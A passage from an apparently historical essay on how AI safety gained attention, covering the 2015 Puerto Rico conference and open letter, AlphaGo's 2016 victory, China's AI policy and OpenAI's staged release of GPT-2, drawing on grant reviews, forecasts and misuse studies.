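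The drafters discussed the intelligence explosion last and introduced it with quotations from others. They first quoted the AAAI panel's scepticism, then the document's most alarming passage, a question in Horvitz's plan for the Stanford study about whether superintelligent systems might "threaten humanity".

### What the signatories agreed to

The letter had over 70 signatures from AI scientists and safety researchers at its release, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The Future of Life Institute later counted 11,251 signatures. DeepMind's founders signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. Hawking, Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky also signed, as did Oren Etzioni, despite his scorn for the warnings.

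Yudkowsky and Etzioni could both sign only because the letter did not touch on what divided them. This supports the charge that the letter gained broad agreement by leaving out the content. So do its authors' stated aims. Selman told Popular Science that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria in the press and raise nearer-term concerns. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, said they wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people. Someone could share both aims without believing that AI might escape human control.

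A second FLI letter, from July 2015, makes the charge more convincing. It called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. FLI's review of the year, *2015* (Conn, 2015), lists Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, LeCun, Norvig, Horvitz and Etzioni among those who signed, and all five had also signed the January letter. They were evidently willing to sign a blunt demand when they agreed about the danger, so the caution of the January letter probably reflected real disagreement about loss of control, and not just researchers' dislike of strong language.

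The letter hardly went beyond the 2009 AAAI panel as a statement of belief, and the drafters called their document a natural continuation of such efforts. But the letter dropped the idea of reassuring the public, and it came with a list of problems that a graduate student could start on. The difficult content was in this attachment, which a busy signatory could overlook but a researcher looking for a topic could find. The signatures are therefore not good evidence that thousands of experts feared extinction.

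### Musk's money and the 37 projects

On 15 January Musk publicly committed $10 million to FLI for research on keeping AI beneficial. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) carried FLI's announcement, in which he explained that leading AI researchers were calling safety important and that he agreed with them. They are very unlikely to have persuaded him of the danger, since he had been warning about it for months and already advised FLI, but they gave him people to fund. Before the conference, a donor would have had trouble finding mainstream academics who wanted money to work on AI safety.

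FLI invited proposals straight away. Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that by the end of March about 300 teams had asked for a total of about $100 million, ten times the whole donation. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals, and on 1 July FLI announced that 37 projects would share about $7 million.

Musk had capped his contribution to this round at $6 million, which FLI had to pay out evenly over three years. FLI kept the other $4 million of his gift for later. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because its staff thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The extra money also made it easier to fund one-year and two-year projects. With exactly $2 million to spend each year, FLI could hardly have funded any of these without leaving part of its budget unspent.

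The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre for research on AI policy, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015). This was Bostrom's project, and it received about a fifth of the money. MIRI received $300,000. Grace's small forecasting group received a much smaller grant of $49,310, which could pay for a part-time researcher with some help from Bostrom's institute, according to her *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015). Three other projects aimed to teach machines to learn what people want by observing their behaviour.

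Much of the rest had little to do with superintelligence. Vanian (2015), in *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, described a project on legal liability, which might settle who is responsible when a robot runs a red light. Other teams worked on the economic effects of AI, on weapons, and on systems that could explain their decisions. Daniel Dewey, who oversaw the grants, compared AI research to a nuclear power station, where one engineer makes the reactor more efficient and another makes sure it does not blow up. He thought most of the industry's money was going to the first kind of work.

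FLI advised finalists in the grant competition that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy thought this might have helped drive away some strong proposals from leading institutions, and might partly explain why deep learning, the part of AI that was advancing fastest, was somewhat under-represented.

### Open Philanthropy's account

Soares attended with a cause to promote, but Open Philanthropy was still undecided. Its staff described the process of deciding in GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), published that August. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that ran the Open Philanthropy Project jointly with a foundation, Good Ventures. The staff already knew the arguments and thought the stakes were high. They were trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists had taken so little interest, which might have meant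 that the arguments were poor. When they heard about a coming conference on the subject, they paused the inquiry until they had attended it. In March 2015 they made AI risk a priority cause.

This is good evidence that the conference mattered to a major funder. The staff wrote within months of the event and described a specific doubt that it was well suited to resolve. But the conference does not explain why they first looked at AI, since their list of sources includes conversations with Russell and two other leading AI researchers between February and April 2014, before *Superintelligence* came out. Puerto Rico more plausibly affected when they committed themselves, and it led to a grants programme they could join.

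The staff were less sure what to make of the letter. If the signatories really supported research on loss of control, that was a reason to take the problem seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, people well placed to examine the danger were failing to do so, which was also worrying. Both points have some merit, but together they mean that the staff would have counted the signatures as a reason to take the problem seriously whatever the signatories believed. The staff's long search for a sophisticated case against preparing for the risks gave them better grounds for concern. They had asked senior computer scientists and found most of the objections unconvincing.

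Two years later, Open Philanthropy's staff had a mixed view of the grants. In *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), they judged four of the 37 projects particularly likely to help the field grow. They thought nine more were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them directly, and that these probably would not have happened without the programme. But eight grants had gone to people or groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The staff thought these recipients were fairly likely to have done similar work anyway, and said much the same of some of the six policy and strategy projects.

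They had also become more worried about researchers who called their existing work safety research without changing it. This makes the 300 applications weaker evidence that researchers had changed their minds, since applicants may have wanted the grants without being interested in safety.

FLI credited the programme with 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees organised or attended. Open Philanthropy's staff believed it had made safety research look more legitimate, though they could not say by how much. Their best example involved the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research. As they understood it, an official there contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell then pressed for similar language in one of the agency's calls for proposals. FLI staff read Open Philanthropy's review before publication, but it still contained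 plenty of criticism.

### What the conference owed to earlier work

Soares published his post the day before MIRI opened its summer fundraiser, so he had a financial reason to tell donors that the turning point had come and that MIRI was ready to grow. MIRI had also gained directly, receiving $300,000, equal to about a quarter of its 2014 revenue. None of this makes his description of the meeting false, and other participants could easily have contradicted it at the time. But in the same post he thanked MIRI's long-time backers and traced much of the momentum to early meetings and blogs. If he was right, January 2015 was partly when years of earlier work became visible.

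Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who helped to pay for the conference, described that work in detail in his talk there. In 2009 he had met Yudkowsky and found his argument convincing, but saw that almost no influential people would listen to someone outside both industry and academia. So he helped to found CSER, whose Cambridge base and distinguished advisers made the subject harder to dismiss. He approached Hassabis in 2011, and later invested in DeepMind, joined its board and promoted safety there. He did the same on a smaller scale at the AI company Vicarious. DeepMind then helped to organise the conference, and the founders of both companies signed the letter.

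In the same talk, Tallinn thanked the many people in the room who had already signed the open letter, so some of the agreement existed before the debate on the intelligence explosion had finished. FLI's own review of the year, by contrast, suggests that three days of discussion produced the agreement. It says, perhaps correctly, that few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the conference and that essentially everyone had signed by the end.

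FLI had also chosen the guests. Tegmark (2015) reported in *Let's Get Prepared!* that most of the AI researchers at the conference thought there was a better than even chance that machines would match people at every mental task within the researchers' lifetimes. But people who accept an invitation to spend a long weekend discussing the future of AI are likely to expect more from AI than their colleagues do. This selection matters less for the claim that the meeting changed what researchers did, because several of the guests ran laboratories or scientific societies, and others could follow their example without having been there.

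The effect of progress in AI is harder to separate from that of the conference, because deep learning had advanced so far since the AAAI panel met. Russell told Khatchadourian that nearly all his colleagues had seen progress they had not expected. His own example was a video of a four-legged robot that quickly regained its balance after one of its designers tried to kick it over. Without these advances, the guests might well have been as sceptical as the panel. Researchers might still have changed their minds if the conference had not taken place, but more slowly and one at a time, with no common list of problems or grants to apply for. The conference probably sped up and organised a change that had already begun.

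According to Popular Science, FLI began planning the conference at least six months ahead, so planning was under way by about the time *Superintelligence* appeared. The book's success was not the reason for holding the conference, though it may have made some people keener to attend.

### How reporters read the letter

FLI kept journalists out of the hotel but could not control their coverage of the letter. The headline of the BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* was wrong, since the signatories had asked for more research. The story also repeated Hawking's warning from December. Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, began with a "sociopathic supercomputer" that could enslave mankind, though he put it decades away. Jalopnik published *Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You* four days after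 the letter. Tegmark complained that within a day the media had called the letter apocalyptic.

Some coverage was accurate. Two University of Washington professors had signed, and the university's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) quoted the letter's mild wording. Popular Science went further and accused other journalists of lying to their readers. After Musk announced his donation and spoke of scenarios from which human civilisation would not recover, the magazine had to add that it had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence.

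The reporters had misdescribed the letter, but they were right about what worried some of the people behind it. FLI was founded to reduce risks that could wipe out humanity, and the drafters had left that fear out of the letter to win over researchers. The press included it in their coverage, usually citing Hawking and Musk. Newspaper readers therefore mostly got a repeat of the 2014 warnings, while the letter's milder message reached researchers who read the text.

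### Asilomar in 2017 and the return to Puerto Rico

FLI held a second conference in 2017 at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years before. Many of the participants signed a list of 23 principles, which went well beyond a request for research. One was that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another was that an arms race in autonomous weapons should be avoided. The last was a version of Bostrom's common good principle for superintelligence.

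Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who later led the AI company Anthropic, both signed the principles, though neither had been in Puerto Rico. Two years after FLI had left the word "superintelligence" out of its letter, leading developers were willing to sign a statement about it, which suggests that the change of 2015 lasted. But signing required no sacrifice, and nobody could enforce the principles. In 2025 Tegmark found them depressing to reread, because he thought competition between companies and countries had compromised nearly all of them.

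In January 2019 FLI returned to Puerto Rico for a conference called Beneficial AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. The 2015 conference had also covered human-level AI, between sessions on jobs and the law, but under the broader title "The Future of AI".

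## AlphaGo's victory in 2016

The book, the warnings and the open letter concerned machines that did not exist yet, but anyone could watch AlphaGo play. In March 2016 DeepMind's program beat Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a game many people had expected computers to keep losing for years.

Those who call AlphaGo's victory the turning point think the demonstration persuaded people whom arguments had not. Many AI researchers had dismissed Bostrom because they thought capable machines were far off. A result that arrives early is more direct evidence against that belief than another book could be. The victory also influenced laypeople. *AlphaGo and Our Dystopian AI Future* (2016), a blog post written a few weeks after the match, expresses a former AI sceptic's new worry that AI "might be for real".

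### Why Go seemed out of reach

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto explained in *Go-bot, Go* (2014) why the method that had succeeded in chess did not work for Go. A chess program builds a branching tree of its possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those. It then scores the positions at the ends of the branches and picks the move that leads to the best position it can force.

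The search tree grows much too fast in Go. A chess player has about 40 possible moves each turn, while a Go player can have more than 250. After one move by each side, there are 400 possible sequences in chess and 129,960 in Go. Scoring positions is an even bigger problem. A chess program can get a fair estimate by adding up the values of the pieces, since a queen is worth more than a pawn almost anywhere. The value of a Go stone depends on the stones around it and on which groups will survive. Experts judge this from long experience, which they find hard to put into rules.

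From about 2005, programmers worked around the scoring problem with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, does this many thousands of times, and counts the wins. If random games that begin with move A end in a win 73% of the time, and those that begin with move B only 54%, A looks better. The program then spends more time on the promising moves. By 2014 the best programs played like very strong amateurs, but progress had slowed. Schaeffer and his co-authors, who had built a leading program, believed that computers would eventually match the top professionals, but they didn't predict when.

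### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks for judgement. An early public sign that this could work came in December 2014, when *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang et al., 2014) described a network trained on records of professional games. The network predicted the expert's move in 55% of positions. Without looking ahead, it played as well as a search program that simulated two million positions per move. Ilya Sutskever, one of its designers, left Google a year later to help found OpenAI.

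*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a survey of the field, describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo in stages. The engineers first trained a policy network to imitate human experts by giving each possible move in a position a probability. They then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted it to make the moves that led to wins more likely. They used games of this kind to train a value network, which outputs a single number estimating who will win from a given position.

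During a game, AlphaGo used these networks to steer its search. It worked its way down the tree from the current position, and at each step followed the move with the highest total of two quantities:

average result of the move so far + bonus

where the bonus is proportional to

policy network's probability for the move ÷ (1 + number of times the search has tried it)

At first the policy network's bonus dominated, so the search looked at moves that a human expert would probably consider. As the search tried a move more often, the bonus shrank and the move's results counted for more. When the search reached a new position, it scored it by combining the value network's estimate with the outcome of a quick simulated game, and passed this score back up the tree. AlphaGo then played the move it had explored most. The policy network let it skip most of the 250 possible moves, and the value network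 evaluated positions, which earlier programmers had been unable to write adequate rules for.

### The match in Seoul

In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil in a private match. Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the result on 27 January in *AlphaGo*. The program had also won 494 of 495 games against other programs, according to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. It then played Lee Sedol, a much stronger player than Fan, in a public match in Seoul from 9 to 15 March.

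The best-known moment of the match was AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game, which looked so odd that professional commentators took it for a mistake. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts that the engineers checked the program and found it had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move. AlphaGo had learned to predict human moves, but its search had rated this one higher than the moves a human was likely to play. Lee took more than twelve minutes to reply and went on to lose the game. He said that he had thought of AlphaGo as a calculator of probabilities, but this move persuaded him it was creative.

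Lee won the fourth game, in which AlphaGo played some plainly bad moves. So the program was stronger than one of the world's best players but still had faults he could exploit.

### Did it come ten years early?

*From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), an essay for the match's tenth anniversary, says that AlphaGo reached its goal a decade before many experts thought possible. *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016), written a week after the match ended, says that only months earlier most AI researchers would have expected this to take another decade. However, nobody seems to have surveyed researchers at the time, so the claim depends on which forecasts one picks.

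Some forecasters thought Go programs might need another decade or more to reach world champion strength. In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, a veteran of game-playing AI who had made a famous bet about computer chess in 1968 expected this to happen in "2035 or thereabouts". Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, guessed in 2014 that it might take ten years, though he said he did not like making predictions. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that if programs kept improving at their recent rate, they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

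Other forecasts were much more accurate. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and estimated four years, one year too early. Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a form of poker, said in early 2015 that it would take five years at most. Just before the match, users of the forecasting websites Metaculus and Good Judgment Open put AlphaGo's chance of beating Lee at about 65%.

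Forecasters were most surprised in January, when DeepMind announced the win over Fan and the Metaculus estimate that a program would beat a professional rose from about 30% to 90%. People who followed the field changed their minds because of a scientific paper and a press announcement, six weeks before the match against Lee Sedol. The match mattered more for people who had not been paying attention.

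The earlier forecasts also assumed that computer Go would remain a small-scale effort. A single programmer had done most of the work on some of the best programs. DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, and the largest version it tested before the match ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. Much of the gain came from this hardware. AlphaGo probably arrived a few years ahead of the trend, partly because a rich company decided to try.

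### What researchers and safety writers concluded

Stuart Russell, one of several experts Conn asked about the result, saw nothing radically new in the design. Tree search had its roots in 1913, neural networks in the 1940s and reinforcement learning in the 1950s. Most researchers had assumed that Go would require a new way for programs to break the board into parts, as people do. Russell had hoped for this because it would also have been useful in the real world, but known methods were enough. He concluded that these methods "may be more powerful than we thought", and added that he was glad the score had not been 5-0.

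FLI's Victoria Krakovna, a machine-learning researcher, called the result another indication that AI was progressing faster than even many experts had anticipated. DeepMind had made a large advance by combining existing parts, so she thought general AI might need fewer further breakthroughs than people believed. AlphaGo confirmed a worry about AI that she already had. Her word "another" also suggests she saw the match as one point in a series, closer to Kingdon's slow indicators than to a single decisive event.

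Other experts drew conclusions that had little to do with safety. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson discussed whether people who lost their jobs could do the new ones. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish objected that public fear about the future distracted from present problems of bias and privacy. Conn reported that AI researchers did not expect AlphaGo to lead to humanity's destruction soon, although news reports described growing fear of AI in South Korea.

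Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, tried to draw safety lessons while the match was still going on. In the early games, professionals judged Lee to be level or ahead, then found that he had lost. Yudkowsky explained that human players build up a visible lead, whereas AlphaGo played only to maximize its chance of winning, and half a point is enough to win. Someone watching for the usual signs of danger would have seen nothing wrong until the end. Yudkowsky thought that people in conflict with a smarter machine might be in the same position. He did not think AlphaGo was hiding its strength, since it probably did not know it was playing a human.

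He also mocked Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars. He wrote that it had taken only five months, the time between the matches with Fan and Lee, to get from the first person on Mars to too many.

After Lee won the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note that the result had at least partly invalidated his analysis, and that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs". A 2014 exhibition game weakens the lesson further. Crazy Stone, a program far from superhuman, gave up points while it was eleven ahead, because it too counted only wins. The strange style came from the goal the programmers had set. Like the robot vacuum cleaner, it illustrates the alignment problem but shows little about superior intelligence.

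The blogger's worry in April 2016 is evidence that concern outlasted the match, but it comes from only one person. Another layman, who had expected Go to remain beyond computers for decades, later recalled that his excitement and "mild sense of doom" had soon faded. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in June 2016, only three months after the match, which was probably too soon for the match to have been the main reason for the paper.

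### Yudkowsky and Hanson on fast takeoff

AlphaGo also revived a 2008 dispute between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson about "foom", their slang for a takeoff in which a single AI system quickly outgrows the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought that one small team could build such a system if it had a good enough insight into the design, or architecture, of a mind. Hanson thought that ability comes from a great deal of accumulated knowledge and many specialised tools, which firms would develop separately and sell to one another.

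In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which used one network instead of AlphaGo's several. It learned without any human games, starting from random moves and playing against itself, and reached a superhuman level after three days. It also needed far less hardware to play, only four of Google's specialised chips.

In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. He argued that DeepMind had built a better player by discarding the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over centuries, whereas Hanson's theory implied that a newcomer without such knowledge would be held back. DeepMind had also pulled ahead of everyone without buying parts from other companies. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to playing far better than any human, although no program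 had been improving its own design. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not foreseen such fast progress and would have lost money betting against it, because reality had turned out more extreme than his own position.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Programs had long been better than people at sorting lists, for example, and this had not brought general AI any closer. He doubted that one system could outgrow the whole world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. After the 2016 match, he had argued that a single firm often makes a sudden leap with a single product, while a whole nation grows steadily because it averages over thousands of firms. He compared a Go program to a product and said that a general AI would have to be more like a nation. He asked his opponents for statistics on many software projects,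 to see whether AI advances in bigger jumps than other software.

Both men had a point. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a simple method can make a large store of human expertise unnecessary, which was unlikely under Hanson's theory. But it is weak evidence about how quickly a system could become good at everything, because it only played Go. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that large, sudden innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance would count against his view, and it is fair to ask why AlphaGo Zero was not one.

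GPT-2 and GPT-3 later provided a better test of the question. Years after Yudkowsky's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented that much of it also applied to these models, since a simple design with a great deal of computing power had beaten many specialised programs at once. The models worked on a wide range of tasks, which answers part of Hanson's objection. But several laboratories soon had similar ones, so they do not support the idea of a single team leaving everyone else behind.

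### What a board game can show

Even a perfect Go player might reveal nothing about general intelligence. *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018) argues that Go has almost every property that makes a problem easy for a machine. Nothing is random or hidden, the rules never change, the score is clear, and a computer can simulate a whole game with very little computation. The only real difficulty is the number of possible moves. AlphaGo Zero could learn from millions of practice games because its mistakes did no harm, whereas nobody can practise running a hospital that way.

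A commenter on the forum post *[Link] AlphaGo* made a similar objection in early 2016, after Yudkowsky had called the win over Fan a big deal for general AI. The commenter wrote that the same reasoning would have applied when computers beat people at draughts and then at chess. Observers could have announced each time that machines had mastered a key part of human thought and that the rest was engineering, and after chess they would have been wrong for at least two decades.

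Supporters can answer that AlphaGo's method mattered most. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used the same approach to teach itself chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. In his anniversary essay, Hassabis calls AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical statements, the most direct descendant of AlphaGo. He also says the win convinced him that the technology was ready for science. DeepMind later built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned him a share of a Nobel prize in 2024. AlphaFold's link to AlphaGo is looser, because it learned from protein structures that scientists had already worked out rather than by competing with itself. The models behind ChatGPT were first trained to predict text, not to play games.

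The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who took AlphaGo as proof that general AI was near. Yudkowsky himself wrote that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI". The objection is weaker against Russell and Krakovna's conclusion, which was about forecasts. Many specialists had misjudged how far existing methods would go on a problem they knew very well, and their confidence that dangerous AI was far away rested on the same kind of judgement about a problem they understood much less.

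In their anniversary accounts, Hassabis, Lee and Dean describe AlphaGo as changing what people thought AI could do, but none of them describes it as the moment they began to worry about losing control of AI. Hassabis credits the match with beginning the modern era of AI, and his essay is entirely about scientific discovery, with nothing on safety. He can be expected to celebrate because he runs the company that won, but Lee, who lost, took a similar view. He called AlphaGo a preview of the AI era and a "roadmap from the future". Dean, who teaches AlphaGo to students at Cornell, stresses how standard its parts were.

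### China's "Sputnik moment"

The effect on governments is easiest to see in China, where people have played Go for more than 2,500 years. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States into a space race. He wrote that more than 280 million people in China watched the match with Lee Sedol, while Hassabis gives a figure of over 200 million worldwide. The two figures cannot both be right if they count viewers the same way, and both measure interest in a Go match rather than in AI policy.

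*The New York Times* reported in 2017 that two professors who had advised Chinese officials on AI also compared the match to Sputnik. This is better evidence because the professors were in a position to know how officials had reacted, though researchers who hope for more funding have some reason to describe the match as a shock.

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth over a trillion yuan, about $150 billion at the time. Two months earlier AlphaGo had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. That match is unlikely to have prompted the plan, because the science minister had said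 in March that his ministry was already drafting one. The authorities also stopped Chinese websites from showing the games live, which suggests they did not treat the match as a national wake-up call.

China's push to develop AI also began before the 2016 match with Lee, although that match fits the timing better. In March 2015 Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, proposed a state-backed "China Brain" project to develop AI. That July the State Council listed AI among eleven priorities in its "Internet Plus" strategy for bringing digital technology into the economy. A draft five-year plan that mentioned AI was already before the national legislature when Lee played his first game. Chinese officials could also read the American government's AI reports of October 2016 while working on their own plan.

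In Kingdon's terms, the proposals already existed and AlphaGo gave them a symbol. It probably helped turn AI from one item on a long list into a national priority with its own targets, and to do so sooner. That makes it a partial cause of a lasting rise in attention, though the attention went mostly to catching up with the United States.

The plan warned that AI could disrupt employment, invade privacy and challenge law and ethics, and it called for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" can also mean free of dependence on foreign suppliers, so the phrase is not clear evidence of concern that AI might escape human control. The plan aimed to have a first set of laws and ethical rules, and some ability to assess the safety of AI systems, by 2025. Most of its pages dealt with research, industry, talent and national strength.

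More specific concern came later, mainly through scientists. In October 2018 the computer scientist Gao Wen lectured the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, on AI. At the same session Xi Jinping called for work to assess and prevent AI's potential risks. In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and several universities and companies issued the Beijing AI Principles. The principles, in which Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences played a leading part, encouraged continued research on the risks of general AI and superintelligence. A month later a government expert committee led by Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, published principles for responsible AI.

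By then three years had passed since the match, and Chinese researchers had been taking part in an international debate that included the Asilomar principles of 2017. AlphaGo may have helped indirectly, by making AI important enough for the Politburo to want a lecture on it, but it more directly strengthened the rivalry between states.

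## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

Unlike DeepMind's AlphaGo, which could only play Go, GPT-2 could write passable English on almost any subject, so OpenAI had to consider what strangers might do with a copy of it. AI researchers usually put their models online for anyone to download, but in February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2 and kept the larger ones to itself.

On this view, GPT-2 was the turning point because it made safety a practical decision about a real model. Bostrom had written about machines that nobody could build yet, and the Puerto Rico letter had only called for more research. OpenAI gave up some of the goodwill that researchers earn by sharing their work, and other laboratories with similar models then had to choose whether to follow. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, quotes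 an OpenAI employee who had helped to write a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. The employee thought that it was harder to do something about publication rules than to talk about them.

### What GPT-2 could do

*Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, described GPT-2 as a model trained only to predict the next word in a text. The training text came from 8 million web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and rated well. To write, the model takes an opening passage, estimates which words are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT.

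In the best-known sample, OpenAI gave the model two sentences about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued with a nine-paragraph news story featuring an invented evolutionary biologist, Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. A former OpenAI intern, writing in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), was "pretty shocked" by the story. In late 2016 the same person had searched an earlier dialogue model's output for a single sentence that made sense in context.

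GPT-2 also had some ability to answer questions, summarise and translate without training for those tasks, though specialised systems did much better. It repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. About half its samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable, but it could do badly on technical ones.

### What OpenAI actually said

OpenAI's staff tried out the model throughout its development in 2018. A senior employee told Shevlane that colleagues had urged him not to release it before the American elections that November. Around the end of the year, he sat in an airport generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and was startled by how good the model had become. In January 2019, Google researchers described generating long, realistic articles as an exciting possible use of a similar model. OpenAI expected Google to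 publish such models without debating the risks, and wanted to raise the subject first. The employee added that withholding GPT-2 was partly "a symbolic thing" to show that a laboratory could depart from the default.

In its announcement, OpenAI attributed the decision to "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam, and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It also acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model.

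OpenAI said that harm was possible and that people needed time to prepare, which did not rule out publishing the model later. Many people remember it as saying that GPT-2 was "too dangerous to release", and *GPT-2*, an anonymous set of study notes, still describes this as the official verdict, but the phrase does not appear in the announcement. OpenAI was partly responsible for the misunderstanding because it withheld the model, spoke of malicious uses and let journalists try it before other scientists could.

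In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again within six months. In May it adopted a "staged release", as MIT Technology Review noted, and it eventually published four versions of GPT-2.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement, a technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | A large set of sample outputs and a simple detector |
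| August | 774 million | A first report and a model contract for sharing with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and the final report |

### The evidence gathered between the steps

OpenAI gave four research institutions access to the larger models. Its standard contract required partners to submit their papers for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and allowed OpenAI to block a paper only on safety grounds. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the final report, contains the findings. Miles Brundage, who had reviewed *Superintelligence* four years earlier, was at OpenAI by then.

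Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In their first study, 72% of one group found the model's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. A person had first picked the best samples, as a propagandist might. The second study tested stories without human selection. Each of the three larger models wrote 300 stories from the first sentence of a report about a seized North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people then rated how believable, accurate and clear a story was. On a scale of 1 to 10, the average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

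Some readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Several suspected "fake news", but none of them suggested that a machine might have written it. This is good evidence that GPT-2 could pass for a human reporter with people who were not expecting a machine. However, the evidence is limited to stories about one foreign news event, and it does not show that such stories would spread or change anyone's opinions.

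To study propaganda, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts. The resulting models quickly picked up each movement's vocabulary and mostly kept to its ideology, although the white supremacist model's output attacked Christianity for a few lines before returning to Islam. The extra training also made the text much harder for an existing detector to recognise as machine-written. The other two partners, the Universities of Oregon and Texas, studied bias and detection.

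OpenAI's first detector was 88% accurate on text from the smallest model but only 74% accurate on text from the largest, where guessing would score 50%. By November a better detector reached about 95%. Because most text online is genuine, even a detector this accurate could flag more genuine posts than fakes. Suppose that one post in a hundred is machine-written and the detector is wrong about 5% of genuine posts and 5% of fakes. Among 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes but also flag 495 genuine posts, so about five in six flagged posts would be genuine. OpenAI estimated that a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

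The staff also watched forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but none who had made progress, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believed that press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion, so the warning may have given some people the idea of misusing the model. The staff could not see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing, and knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

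### Why OpenAI released the full model

On 5 November OpenAI published the largest version. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* said that the model's output was only slightly more credible than the August model's and that there was no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI also hoped that the full model would help people build detectors, and wanted to give other developers an example of a completed staged release. By then programmers were using the smaller versions to complete code and correct grammar, which made further benefits likely.

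The lack of misuse would be weak evidence on its own, because OpenAI had not yet released the version that worried it most. The Cornell scores strengthen the argument. If the August model was almost as convincing as the full model and had caused no visible harm, releasing the full model probably added little risk, though three months was a short time for harm to become visible.

Withholding the model would also have achieved less, since other groups had already published models of about the same size. The senior employee admitted to Shevlane that this had contributed to the decision.

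### Charges of publicity-seeking and closed science

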